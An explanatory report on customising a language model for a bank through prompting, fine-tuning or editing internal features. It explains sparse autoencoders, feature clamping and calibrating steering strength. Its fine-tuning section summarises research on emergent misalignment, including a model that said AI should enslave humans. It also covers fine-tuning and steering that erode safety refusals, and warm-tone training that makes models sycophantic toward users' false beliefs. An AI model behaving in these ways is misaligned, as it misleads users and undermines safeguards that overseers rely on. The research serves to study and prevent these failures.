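# Editing a language model's internal features instead of fine-tuning it for business use

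## What are the ways to make a language model behave as a company wants?

A large language model is a program that continues text. Given a customer's question, it computes which fragments of text are likely to come next, appends one, and repeats until the answer is complete. Its developer has usually already trained it to follow instructions and hold a conversation, so a company that builds a product on it starts with a model that handles many kinds of tasks competently, in a default style the developer chose.

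There are three ways to change those defaults. In prompting, the company describes the behaviour it wants in text, usually in a "system prompt" that precedes every conversation. In fine-tuning, it trains the model further on chosen examples, which changes the model's weights (also called parameters), the billions of numbers that training produced. In interpretability-based editing, or "editing" for short, engineers find the internal quantities that go with a behaviour and alter them directly. This method grew out of research into how models work internally. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) compares the model to a landscape and each answer to a path across it. Fine-tuning reshapes the landscape, prompting moves the starting point, and editing while the model runs deflects the path.

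A bank might want an assistant on its website to answer questions about accounts, cards and loans. The assistant should be concise, formal and open about uncertainty, and it should not give investment advice. A list like this is a behaviour profile, which is a set of traits, each with a wanted level and, where necessary, a condition. The levels matter because an assistant that was as concise as possible would answer everything in one word. The condition matters most for investment advice, because the assistant should explain what an index fund is but politely refuse to say whether a customer should buy it.

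### Inside the model

When a customer types "Should I move my savings into shares?", the model first splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each into a vector, which is a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, a component called attention moves information between tokens, so the vector for "shares" comes to reflect that the question is about savings. Another component, the multilayer perceptron, processes each token separately and does much of the fact retrieval.

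Both components add their results to a running vector, called the residual stream, rather than overwriting what they receive. Each token has its own vector. Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, compare the residual stream to a shared memory, where one part of the model stores information and later parts retrieve it. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a score for every possible next token.

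Activations are the numbers a model computes as it processes a text. The model computes new activations for each text, while its weights stay the same for every customer until somebody changes them. According to *On representation steering* (Wu, 2025), a typical model with 7 billion weights has 32 layers and a running vector of 4,096 numbers for each token. This running vector is called the residual stream. An answer of a few hundred words therefore involves tens of millions of activations in the residual stream alone, none of them labeled with what it represents.

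### Directions and features

A concept such as formality may not have a neuron of its own. A neuron is a unit whose output is one number among the activations. Some neurons respond to one recognisable thing, but many respond to several unrelated things, and researchers call these polysemantic. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, writes that "each concept is represented across many neurons", and that each neuron takes part in many concepts. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a model with more concepts to represent than neurons stores them as overlapping patterns. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), treats this as a hypothesis, since neurons can also mix meanings in a network with more than enough neurons for its concepts.

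A pattern across many neurons is a direction, meaning a fixed set of amounts by which to raise some numbers and lower others. In the best-known example, with vectors for single words, subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives a vector close to "queen". *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) traces the idea that concepts lie along directions to this 2013 finding by Mikolov and colleagues.

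If formality is also a direction, an analyst can measure how formal a text is, as the model represents it, by checking how far the activations lie along that direction. Adding more of the direction to the activations should make the output more formal. Barez and colleagues regard the idea that concepts are directions as a useful approximation that holds in some settings, and they list concepts that do not fit it, including some that lie along curved surfaces instead of straight lines. They also point out that a direction controlling a behaviour need not be the model's only representation of it. Their example, which is relevant to the bank, is refusal. Researchers have found a direction that pushes a model towards or away from refusing requests, but the model may also represent refusal elsewhere.

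A feature is a direction in activation space that tends to go with a recognisable concept or behaviour. One way to find features is to train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small separate network that learns to approximate each activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Because only a few can be used at once, each feature tends to take on a distinct meaning, matching a pattern that recurs across many texts. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) applied the method to language models and found that the features were easier to interpret, on average, than neurons, by an automated score. To label the features it found in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the interpretability company Goodfire gave another language model passages that activated each feature and had it work out what they had in common (*Understanding and Steering Llama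 3 with Sparse Autoencoders*, 2024). Such a label is a guess about what a feature responds to, and it may not predict how the model will behave when someone turns the feature up.

In 2024, Anthropic gave the most famous demonstration of feature editing. It extracted millions of features from the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of its commercial models. One feature responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to pictures of it. For 24 hours, the public could talk to a version of the model with that feature turned up. When asked how to spend ten dollars, it would recommend driving across the bridge and paying the toll. Anthropic stressed that it had not fine-tuned the model or used a system prompt telling it to play a bridge.

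The demonstration is good evidence that features can cause behaviour as well as accompany it. It is weaker evidence that editing suits a bank, because the model mentioned the bridge in answers where it was irrelevant. Anthropic also said that the millions of features it found were a small subset of the concepts in the model, and that finding them all with the same technique would take far more computation than training the model did. A bank that looks for a feature such as "reluctance to give investment advice" may therefore not find one.

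### Three routes to the same assistant

With prompting, the bank writes a paragraph telling the model to answer briefly and formally, say when it is unsure, and explain investment products without recommending any. The model processes this paragraph before every customer's question. Its weights stay the same, and its activations change only because the text has changed. Wu calls prompting the de facto way of controlling language models. A known weakness is that results can shift with the phrasing of the instructions and the order of any examples in them.

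With fine-tuning, the bank collects or writes conversations in which an assistant behaves as it should, including some in which a customer asks for a stock tip and the assistant refuses. A training program then gradually adjusts the model's weights until its answers resemble the examples. Full fine-tuning adjusts all the weights. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common alternative, leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small added matrices, whose output the model adds to that of the original ones. This cuts the number of trainable values by a factor of a hundred to a thousand with a small loss in quality, according to *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026). In both variants, the bank specifies the behaviour only through examples. It never writes down an instruction such as "formal, but only moderately", and if every example happens to be about mortgages,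 the training program cannot distinguish that accident from the behaviour the bank intended.

To edit the model, the bank's engineers look for directions in its internal activations that are associated with brevity, formality, expressions of doubt and refusal to advise on investments. For each direction, they choose a steering strength, α, which sets how strongly to push the model that way. They can then apply the edit in one of two ways.

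Activation steering adds the chosen vector to the model's activations while it is producing an answer, typically in the residual stream at one layer. If the vector represents an SAE feature, the method is called feature steering, and engineers often "clamp" the feature, which means holding it at a fixed value whatever the customer types. The weights do not change, so turning off the steering restores the original model.

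A weight edit is a targeted, permanent change to a model's parameters, which engineers compute by analyzing the model's internals. Barez and colleagues describe a method called PISCES, which uses an SAE to find parameters that carry an unwanted concept and rewrites them with the concept's features turned negative. No extra software has to run afterwards, but undoing the edit requires a saved copy of the old weights.

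Both kinds of edit require access to the model's internals, so the bank needs either an open-weight model, whose parameters it can download, or a vendor willing to expose the controls.

### Behaviour and knowledge

Unlike the four traits in the bank's profile, the bank's current mortgage rate is a piece of information. A model that finished training last year cannot contain it, and editing the model's features will not add it. Goodfire's *Feature Steering for Reliable and Expressive AI Engineering* (2024), which otherwise argues for editing, recommends fine-tuning to introduce new knowledge, since steering can only draw on what the model already has.

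Even fine-tuning is a doubtful choice for this purpose. *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge* (2026) cites earlier studies in which models had difficulty learning sparse or recent facts from further training on plain text. The usual solution is retrieval, in which a search system finds the relevant page in the bank's documents and places it in the prompt. *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* calls this the default pattern for companies whose assistants must answer from documents the vendor did not train on. However, the assistant will quote last year's rate if the search returns last year's rate sheet. The bank will probably use retrieval for its rates and fees, whichever method it chooses for its profile.

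In research papers, "model editing" often means changing a stored fact. *BiasEdit* (2025) gives the example of a model naming Simon Rattle as principal conductor of the Berlin Philharmonic. A successful edit changes that answer and leaves others alone, such as the orchestra's founding year, 1882. ROME, a well-known method of this type, locates the layer that stores the association, then overwrites the association with a small change to one matrix. Changing stored facts is one part of what this report calls editing, and a bank with a behaviour profile has little use for it.

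It is uncertain whether methods built for editing facts also work for behaviour. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (2026) used model editing to make a model judge as a particular expert would. The edits produced small, useful shifts but often failed when the expert's judgements were far from the model's own. *Probing then Editing Response Personality of Large Language Models* (2025) tried to edit in one personality while the system prompt demanded another, such as an extroverted one. Success varied widely among the six combinations of personalities, whichever editing method was used. A fact can be stored in a few places in a model, but there is less reason to expect this of a manner of answering, because it affects every sentence.

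### The case for editing, and how to test it

Proponents say editing is quicker than fine-tuning, adjustable by degrees, reversible and interpretable. Goodfire wrote that changing a feature is "as easy as testing a new prompt", and that customisation which would have taken months of fine-tuning takes minutes. Ostermann and colleagues add that engineers can apply, adjust or remove an edit instantly, and that each edit explicitly targets a vector at a known layer, a vector that may correspond to a concept people recognise.

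Steering is adjustable and reversible almost by definition, because software can change the strength of the vector it adds or leave the vector out. But a bank can delete a sentence from a system prompt just as fast, and it can detach LoRA's added matrices, so reversibility is an advantage mainly over full fine-tuning. The broader comparison has little evidence behind it. Ostermann and colleagues based their ratings of the three routes on published results rather than new experiments, and call the ratings "indicative rather than definitive". They also note that researchers have mostly compared steering methods with one another or with prompting, and seldom with fine-tuning.

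Every comparison should include prompting because it requires only a paragraph of text. An edit that outperforms fine-tuning but performs worse than a prompt is of little commercial interest. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026), which proposes a new steering method, acknowledges that existing ones still struggle to outperform prompting.

The bank can compare the routes by their effect, side effects and stability. A route has the right effect if the behaviour appears at the level the bank asked for, so that answers become formal but not pompous. Side effects are any other changes in behaviour or ability, such as when making answers shorter also removes the warning about an overdraft fee. A route is stable if the profile holds when all four traits operate together, when customers write in unexpected ways, and when the bank moves to a newer model.

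Auditability is whether people who did not build the system, such as the bank's compliance officers or its regulator, can find out what a specification does. Editing seems to have an advantage here, because a list of features and strengths is short and in plain words, while a fine-tuned model is billions of numbers. But the words are labels that a person or another model attached to directions. Barez and colleagues warn that a steering vector can produce the desired behaviour through unintended pathways, and an auditor who reads "formality, strength 3" cannot see this from the list.

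## How does fine-tuning go wrong?

Fine-tuning trains a model only to match examples. At each step, the training program takes a batch of example conversations and computes the training loss, which measures how improbable the example answers are according to the model. It then changes the weights slightly to make those answers more probable. The procedure doesn't use the company's reasons for choosing its examples.

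Many changes inside the model could lower the loss by about the same amount, and the bank can't choose which of them fine-tuning makes. Suppose the bank's examples include fifty customers who ask about shares and receive a polite refusal. The model could match these examples by learning the bank's actual rule, which is to explain investments without recommending any. It could also match them by refusing whenever the word "shares" appears, or by becoming less forthcoming about everything.

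Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026) treat the unintended effects of fine-tuning as a problem of confounding in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*. The way a dataset is collected ties the task to incidental properties of the data, and the weight updates cannot separate the two. The team fine-tuned a model on right-leaning financial advice from Reddit, and the model's answers on unrelated political topics also moved to the right.

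Changing the training settings may not stop fine-tuning from affecting a model's behaviour on unrelated questions. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice, varying the schedule that sets the size of each weight change. As the loss fell, answers to unrelated questions generally became more harmful, and no schedule gave clearly better behaviour at the same loss.

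### Forgetting and invention

Fine-tuning can make a model lose earlier abilities because it changes weights they depend on. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. The loss of general ability can be small in a project of the size a company might run. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, fine-tuned five models on 3,667 answers rewritten in a friendlier tone. All five scored about as well as before on school mathematics, and four did on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The smallest, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, lost 8.6 percentage points on MMLU.

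Individual facts are more easily lost, particularly when the training examples contain facts that are new to the model. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) describes training a small Qwen model on 8,000 questions it could already answer reliably and 8,000 it could not. Its accuracy on other facts it had known before training rose to 93% while it learned the question format, then fell by about 15 percentage points as it learned the new facts. Without the new facts in the training data, accuracy ended at 96%.

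The fine-tuned model gave made-up answers to questions it had previously got right. Kaplan and colleagues traced this mainly to interference between similar names. Teaching the model that a fictional city called Bergadena is in Greece led to errors about real cities such as Milan. Even a million facts about random codes did almost no harm.

A dataset in which half the facts are new is artificial, but the same researchers also trained on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a public collection of general instructions and answers. Accuracy on known facts ended 7.4 points below the best score in any run, but only 2.6 points below the original model. That is a modest loss for a company that fine-tunes to change the model's style. The loss would probably be larger for a company that trains the model on its product catalogue, since *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025)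 cites work in which models hallucinated more as the share of new knowledge in the data rose.

LoRA prevents less forgetting than its reputation suggests. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024) reports that it forgets less than full fine-tuning but also learns less, and *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) cites later work in which LoRA did not always forget less. In the experiment with new facts, LoRA and several other methods that restrict changes to the weights left accuracy on known facts between 78% and 84%, compared with 78% for standard training. Self-distillation, which penalises the model when its answers drift from those of an earlier copy of itself, kept accuracy at 91%.

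The bank's rates and fees come from retrieval, so it does not need new facts in the weights and has simpler options. It can leave out examples whose answers the model does not already know. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) compares several methods for doing this. The bank can also train only the attention components and freeze the multilayer perceptrons, which do much of the fact recall. When Kaplan and colleagues did this, the model learned the task but almost none of the new facts, and its accuracy on known facts stayed at 93%. A third option is rehearsal, or mixing in examples of the older abilities. *Can Spectral-Clipping Enable Better Learning While Forgetting Less for Low-Rank Adaptation?* (2026) lists it among the established remedies.

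### Weaker refusals

Developers train commercial models to refuse dangerous requests, but further training can weaken those refusals. In 2023, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues found that even harmless data could do this. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) shows the same effect in two 7-billion-parameter models, Llama 2 and Mistral. After the models were fine-tuned on school mathematics, sentiment labelling or code, attempts to extract harmful answers from them succeeded more often. The success rate rose further when the data included some harmful samples.

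The effect can be moderate. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, cite a study by Rim and colleagues in which harmless fine-tuning raised the rate of harmful responses by 6.51% in standard "dense" models. But this failure can occur without any mistake by the company, and screening the data will not reliably prevent it. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) notes that filters can remove openly harmful examples but miss harmless ones that weaken safety. The same paper reviews possible reasons why safety training is fragile. Such training may act mainly on the first few words of an answer, or it may depend on a small part of the weights, which ordinary training can easily disturb.

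The loss is not inevitable, however. The friendlier models that Ibrahim and colleagues trained refused harmful requests about as often as the originals. The researchers had deliberately kept refusals in their training data, in equal proportion with five other kinds of conversation, such as technical and creative ones. They did not train a version without refusals, so it is unclear whether the refusals made the difference. Still, the precaution takes almost no effort. The bank should include refusals of dangerous requests as well as of stock tips, because a model trained to refuse only stock tips gets no practice at refusing dangerous requests.

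### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning a model on a single flawed task can make it behave badly on unrelated subjects. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, on 6,000 coding requests, each paired with an answer that contained an undisclosed security flaw. The resulting model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave hostile or dangerous answers to ordinary questions, such as saying that AI should enslave humans. It gave such answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions, while the original model never did. The researchers called the effect emergent misalignment.

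In control experiments, fine-tuning on secure code did not cause emergent misalignment, and neither did fine-tuning on the same insecure code when the user in the examples had asked for it, for instance to teach a class. The researchers concluded that the intent the examples seemed to convey mattered more than the code itself. Emergent misalignment also differs from the loss of refusals, since the misaligned models typically still refused openly harmful requests.

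The 20% figure overstates how common such answers are. Schreiber and Goldstein note that Betley's team chose the eight questions after the fact because they drew interesting behaviour, and that 48 questions fixed in advance gave a rate of 6%. In their own experiments, they had models trained on insecure code and counterparts trained on secure code complete 240 unfinished sentences. GPT-4o showed the effect again. Of 12 open-weight models, only two, each with more than 200 billion parameters, showed it in both training runs, and three others showed it in one. The result also depends on the data. When Schreiber and Goldstein used reckless medical advice in place of code, all 12 models became misaligned, so a bank that fine-tunes a model of 8 or 30 billion parameters is not safe just because the model is smaller.

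#### Why it spreads

Researchers still disagree about why such a narrow lesson spreads, as *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) acknowledges. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues explain it in terms of "personas", the voices in which a model can answer. They write the probability of an answer as a sum over personas p:

P(answer | question) = Σₚ P(answer | question, p) × P(p | question)

The last factor is the probability that the model adopts persona p for a given question. This normally depends on context, so the model answers a child's question in a teacher's voice and a software question in an engineer's voice. If every training example is in the voice of someone hiding flaws, training makes the model more likely to use that voice for all questions, including those about marriage or boredom.

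Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that fine-tuning does not change a model's whole persona, because the misalignment spreads unevenly. Before fine-tuning, they measured how far each of 822 test prompts lay from the training data in the model's activations. Prompts farther from the training data tended to get less harmful answers after fine-tuning, with an average rank correlation of −0.73, where −1 would be a perfect inverse ordering. Models that were only prompted to be evil did not show this pattern. Changing the format of the same content, such as recasting medical advice as code, also reduced misalignment by 52.5% on average.

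The persona account can explain some unevenness, since it allows context to influence which voice the model uses. But the measurements by Li and colleagues are more useful to a company, which can use them to predict where the damage will be. If some of the bank's example answers about loans are bad, the bank should first check how the model answers similar questions.

#### Precautions and their limits

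One simple precaution is to train for fewer steps. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of their models as they trained them on insecure code. In five of the seven runs that ended in misalignment, they found an earlier copy with at least 90% of the coding skill and no measurable misalignment. With GPT-4o they had no intermediate copies, so they cut the learning rate, which scales each weight change, to 3% of its default. This removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the task performance.

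Betley and colleagues doubt that stopping training early is a solution, because coding performance in their 32-billion-parameter Qwen model kept improving after misalignment had begun. Stopping early could still work if a company is willing to give up the last part of the improvement. With medical advice, however, Schreiber and Goldstein found no stopping point that avoided misalignment and kept 90% of the performance on the task, presumably because reckless medical advice is close to the harmful behaviour they were measuring.

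Including good data in the training set also helps prevent misalignment. Betley and colleagues cite work by Wang and colleagues in which at least 75% of the code examples had to be insecure before misalignment appeared. If that threshold held for other data, a few bad answers in a bank's records would not misalign the model. Repairing a model afterwards is less dependable. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) first found that 40 good examples quickly repaired a model trained on risky financial advice, and that the repair survived another round of bad training. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones, and when the researchers matched the lengths, the model could become misaligned again.

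A remedy may also hide the problem. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites a study of three remedies that reduced misalignment, but particular prompts, some of them harmless, still triggered it.

Most of the evidence comes from fine-tuning on data that researchers made bad on purpose, often with another language model. Zhang and colleagues came closer to ordinary conditions by using human-written answers to chemistry questions from an online forum. The lowest-rated answers caused broad misalignment, and the highest-rated ones also caused some, though less. Even harmless data can make a model slightly less safe, and it is unclear how much of the second result this explains. A company that checks its examples carefully is unlikely to get a model that praises enslaving humanity, but the forum experiment is a reason to test for smaller changes.

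Prompting and editing can also produce misaligned answers. Schreiber and Goldstein cite experiments in which flawed medical or security examples in the prompt produced them 2% to 17% of the time, while insecure code in the prompt had no such effect. They also cite a study in which a single steering vector was enough to cause misalignment.

### A warmer tone and more errors

The most relevant experiment for companies is by Ibrahim and colleagues, because they changed only the tone of voice. They took real conversations between people and chatbots and told GPT-4o to rewrite each answer to be warmer while preserving its meaning and factual accuracy. They then trained five models on the rewritten conversations, going through the data twice. Four were open-weight models of various sizes, trained with LoRA, and the fifth was GPT-4o itself.

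The warm models made more mistakes than the original models on all four sets of test questions, which covered trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. The original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35%, and the warm models' were 7.43 percentage points higher on average. The gap widened to 11.9 points when the user mentioned feeling sad, and to 11 points when the user stated a false belief along with the question. For example, if an unhappy user asks whether the Earth is flat, a warm model might sympathise and agree that it is.

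Fine-tuning in general does not explain the warm models' higher error rates. The researchers trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a "cold" style, which they defined as direct, concise and emotionally neutral. These models did about as well as the originals or better, with error rates between 3 points higher and 13 points lower. The warm models wrote shorter answers, but their error rates were still 6.99 points higher after the researchers adjusted for length. One possible explanation is that people who write warmly often avoid contradicting others, so a model trained to be warm learns to do the same.

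This result is reassuring for the bank, whose profile of concise and formal answers resembles the cold style. A competitor that wants its assistant to sound like a friend has more reason for concern, especially if customers write in when they are worried about debt. The fine-tuning used a standard method and a few thousand examples, which is an ordinary amount. Ibrahim and colleagues caution that real products may use more sophisticated training, and that messages combining emotion, personal disclosure and a factual question may be rare in practice.

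Asking for warmth in the system prompt also reduced accuracy, but the effect was smaller and less consistent across models and tasks. Performance fell most when users stated false beliefs, by 14 points in one model and 12 in another. *Behavioral Assurance for Socially Deployed AI Agents* (Brennan and Cheong, 2026) reports no such loss among 17 characters that differed only in their written descriptions. All of them answered the factual questions correctly, though in very different tones. But those questions came from a small set of prompts and included easy ones, such as one about the Great Wall of China, so the result is weak evidence against the larger study's finding. A prompt seems a safer way to get a warm tone than fine-tuning, but the company should check accuracy either way.

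Training on warm answers that also correct the user might avoid the trade-off. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest it but have not tested it.

### Accidental patterns in a small dataset

A company may also teach its model a rule that happens to hold only in the training examples. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) demonstrates this with restaurant reviews. The researchers selected reviews so that any mention of ambience came with a high score, then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to predict the scores. The model learned to associate ambience with a good review, which made it less accurate on test reviews where the pattern was reversed. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) describes a similar dataset of 4,038 examples, about the size a company might collect.

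The researchers constructed both datasets by removing every review that broke the pattern. A large collection of real conversations would probably contain some exceptions, but a small one, such as the bank's fifty refusals about shares, may not. The obvious precaution is to add conversations that follow the intended rule but break the accidental pattern, such as one in which a customer asks how index funds work and gets a full answer.

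That works only for patterns somebody has noticed. Few people would think to check financial advice, such as that in the Reddit experiment, for political slant. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues reduced the political drift by more than half without labelling the slant beforehand, but their method requires analysing how fine-tuning changes the weights.

*Inoculation Prompting* offers a simpler technique for known patterns. During training, the researchers added an instruction to give higher scores to reviews that mention ambience. The model could then match the training examples by following the instruction. When tested without the instruction, it did much better on the reversed reviews than a model trained in the ordinary way. However, the technique can make a model more willing to show harmful behaviour when explicitly asked, as it did for two of six models in a study cited by *Emergent Misalignment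 Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*.

### Testing before release

The standard tests would not have caught the problem with warm models, because most of them did as well as before on general knowledge, mathematics and refusals. They made more errors on other questions, and the increase was largest when users were sad or mistaken. The bank should therefore write some of its test questions the way its customers do, including customers who are upset or confidently wrong about overdraft fees.

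A single measure of safety is not enough either. Of the 15 cases in which Schreiber and Goldstein found either broad misalignment or a loss of truthfulness, only five had both. Tests also need to separate damage done by the content of the training data from damage that any fine-tuning would do. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* does this by comparing each fine-tuned model with the model it started from and pairing each flawed dataset with a matched harmless one.

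Brennan and Cheong propose running the same scenarios with and without social pressure, such as flattery or disagreement, and repeating them whenever the model changes. A company that fine-tunes would have to repeat these tests after every round of training, and again when its vendor retires the base model. A company that relies on a prompt also needs them, but if a test fails, the company can change a sentence in the prompt and rerun the test the same day.

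## How can a behaviour profile be written as feature activations?

A company that edits features describes the behaviour it wants as a list of settings instead of leaving it implicit in examples. To implement the bank's requirement that answers be formal, someone has to choose which feature to change, what value to give it, and when the change applies.

Goodfire built an interface for writing behaviour profiles as feature activations in two Llama models. In an example from its documentation, an engineer searches for "formal writing style" and "casual writing style", sets the formal feature to 0.5 and the casual one to −0.3, and saves the result as a small file that other programs can load. Goodfire marked the interface as deprecated in February 2026, but the file is still a clear example of a machine-readable profile.

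### How one setting changes the model

An SAE has two halves. The encoder takes an activation x, which is the running vector for one token at one layer, and computes how active each feature is:

z = σ(xW_enc + b_enc)

W_enc is a grid of numbers and b_enc is a list, both learned in training, and z contains one value per feature. The function σ sets weak values to zero. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, used SAEs that set a feature's value to zero if it falls below that feature's own threshold. The SAEs in *Qwen-Scope* (2026), which the Qwen team trained on its own models, keep only the 50 or 100 largest values. Those for an 8-billion-parameter model have about 64,000 features at each layer, so nearly all of z is zero for any one token.

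The decoder rebuilds the activation from the features:

x̂ = zW_dec + b_dec

Each feature f has its own row in W_dec, which is the feature's direction, d_f. The decoder multiplies each active feature's direction by the feature's value in z, adds up the results, and adds the fixed offset b_dec. The result, x̂, only approximates x, and the difference, e = x − x̂, is the reconstruction error.

To clamp feature f at a value α, the software replaces z_f with α, leaves the rest of z alone, runs the decoder and adds the error back. Without the last step, the model would lose everything about the text that the SAE had failed to capture. If z′ is the altered list, the new activation is:

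x′ = z′W_dec + b_dec + e

Since e = x − zW_dec − b_dec, the offset cancels:

x′ = x + (z′ − z)W_dec

The lists z′ and z differ only in entry f, where the difference is α − z_f. This leaves:

x′ = x + (α − z_f)d_f

Suppose an activation had only three numbers, x = (2, 1, 0), and the formality feature had the direction d_f = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and the current value z_f = 1.5. Clamping the feature at α = 4 adds 4 − 1.5 = 2.5 times the direction, or (1.5, 2, 0), and gives x′ = (3.5, 3, 0). If the bank clamps several features of the same SAE, the software adds one such term for each.

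Clamping is therefore activation steering in which the software recalculates the push for every token. If the feature is already at 4, nothing changes, and if it is at 6, the clamp lowers it. Ordinary steering adds the same amount regardless of the text. Goodfire's code labelled each stored edit either "pin" or "nudge", which appears to be the same distinction. Neuronpedia, a public tool for exploring features, also offers a cap, which only stops activations from going past a set point along a direction.

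A clamp works well if the bank wants moderate formality, because it can lower the feature's activation as well as raise it. But it also acts on tokens where the feature would normally be inactive, such as the digits of an account number.

### What a strength means

Researchers measure strength on different scales. Jørgensen and Hansen tried clamping features to values from 100 to 575 in a Gemma model. Zhang, Wang and Su (2026), in *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs*, multiplied a feature's direction by the largest activation seen in training, and then by a coefficient between −5 and 5, so a strength of 1 adds as much of the feature as the model normally shows at its peak. Goodfire's values typically ran from −1 to 1. A profile that lists "formality, strength 3" therefore also needs to name the scale.

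Even with a scale, the bank cannot tell from the number how formal the answers will be. In *Persona Dosing*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) solved this by steering a model at several strengths for each trait and having another language model score the answers from 0 to 100. They then fitted a curve that never falls as the strength rises. To request a score of 60, they looked up the lowest strength at which the curve reached 60.

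In tests on new questions, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model set to target sycophancy levels of 20, 40, 60 and 80 had average scores of 12.9, 37.1, 56.3 and 80.5. The strength needed to reach a given score differed by trait. In a retrained version of the same system, a score of 60 required a strength of 1.22 for "evil", 0.87 for sycophancy and 0.61 for making things up. Depending on the model, the curves reached only 14 to 22 of the 28 combinations of trait and level. For the combinations they reached, the average error was about 5 or 6 points.

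Jin and colleagues steered with a small trained network rather than with SAE features, but a company could calibrate any steering strength in the same way, as long as the trait grows with the strength, which it does only up to a point. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, studied 50 behaviours in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. As the strength rose from low levels, the trait typically became more visible, peaked, and then faded, while the answers became steadily less coherent. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) therefore frames the practical question as how strongly a company can steer a model before the damage to its other abilities becomes too great.

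The bank should describe the level of formality it wants by what a customer would notice, and record the strength that produced that level in tests. When the bank moves to another model, the description stays the same, but someone has to measure the strength again.

### Choosing the features

The quickest way to find a feature is to search the labels. Goodfire's documentation page *Accessing Features* describes a function that compares a phrase with every feature's label and returns the closest matches, ten by default. The bank's engineers could find candidate features for "formal writing style" within seconds.

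They would then have to check whether the candidate features affect the model's behaviour. A feature's label usually comes from the texts that activate it, and Zhang, Wang and Su observed that turning up a feature that is active when a trait is present does not always change the trait. *Controlling Tool Use with Heading-Specific Activation Steering* (2026) documents a similar gap in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. A simple classifier could use the activations to distinguish the start of a coding step from the start of a reasoning step almost perfectly. But how well a direction separated the two kinds of step poorly predicted how well it controlled them.

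Choosing the wrong feature can do harm. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), steering with a randomly chosen feature cut refusals to nearly zero, even for unsafe requests.

One remedy is to label features by their effects. Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Many Are My Names*, steered a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model with one feature at a time. They gave a second language model 72 steered answers and 36 ordinary ones, and asked it to describe what had changed. They were looking for features that distinguish the model's default assistant from characters it plays. At layer 17 of 34, they kept 225 features, of which 48 altered the tone, for example by making it more formal, childlike or gritty. At layer 9, only 5 of 108 did. If other models are similar, the bank should look for features that control formality in the middle layers.

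#### Contrasting examples

The engineers can also collect texts with and without the trait and see which features differ, instead of searching for a word. Goodfire automated this in a tool called Auto Steer. The engineer types a description such as "be concise and direct". According to Goodfire's *Auto Steer* page, the software generates contrasting examples, identifies the features that best distinguish them, determines a value for each feature, and returns the set of edits. *Mind the Performance Gap* (Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues, 2026) describes the output as pairs of a feature number and a value, which is the format a machine-readable profile requires. In the paper's tests, the edits also made models less accurate.

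The features selected depend on the examples. In Goodfire's demonstration, the formal example is a polite reply and the informal one is "Arr my spirits be high...". The features that separate these two may represent pirate speech more than informality.

Zhang, Wang and Su tried to prevent such accidents when they looked for personality features. They used pairs of sentences that shared a situation and a grammatical structure and differed only in how the person behaved. For each feature, they compared the share of texts in which it was active on either side:

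Δ_f = |P(z_f > 0 in texts with the trait) − P(z_f > 0 in texts without it)|

They shortlisted features with a large difference, steered the model with each one at strengths from −5 to 5, and kept only those whose effect grew steadily with strength. The bank could do the same with pairs of answers, one formal and one casual, that contain the same information.

Engineers can also work backwards from a single bad answer. In a case study by the Qwen team, a model mixed Chinese into its reply to an English prompt. The team ranked the features by how active they were in that reply and found feature 6159, which is associated with Chinese text. Suppressing it removed the Chinese. The case study does not show how often this method works.

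#### Ranking features by trait

A trait may need more than one feature. In *Mechanistic Personality Analysis of LLMs Steering Personality via Latent Feature Interventions*, Courtis and Hu (2026) ranked features for each of the "Big Five" personality traits. They had an 8-billion-parameter model write 12,000 status updates that expressed the traits to different degrees, then selected those at the high and low ends of each trait. They averaged the activations in each group, ran both averages through an SAE encoder, and ranked the features by the difference between the two results. They made the largest shifts to the features near the top of each list.

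For each trait, Courtis and Hu still had to choose how many features to use and how strongly to adjust them. They tried many combinations and kept the one that best balanced the trait against accuracy on MMLU, a test of broad knowledge. They turned nine features up and four down for extraversion, and 25 up for openness to experience.

The ranking can miss a feature that is strong in only a few texts. Courtis and Hu encoded an average activation, and such a feature can fall below its threshold in the average.

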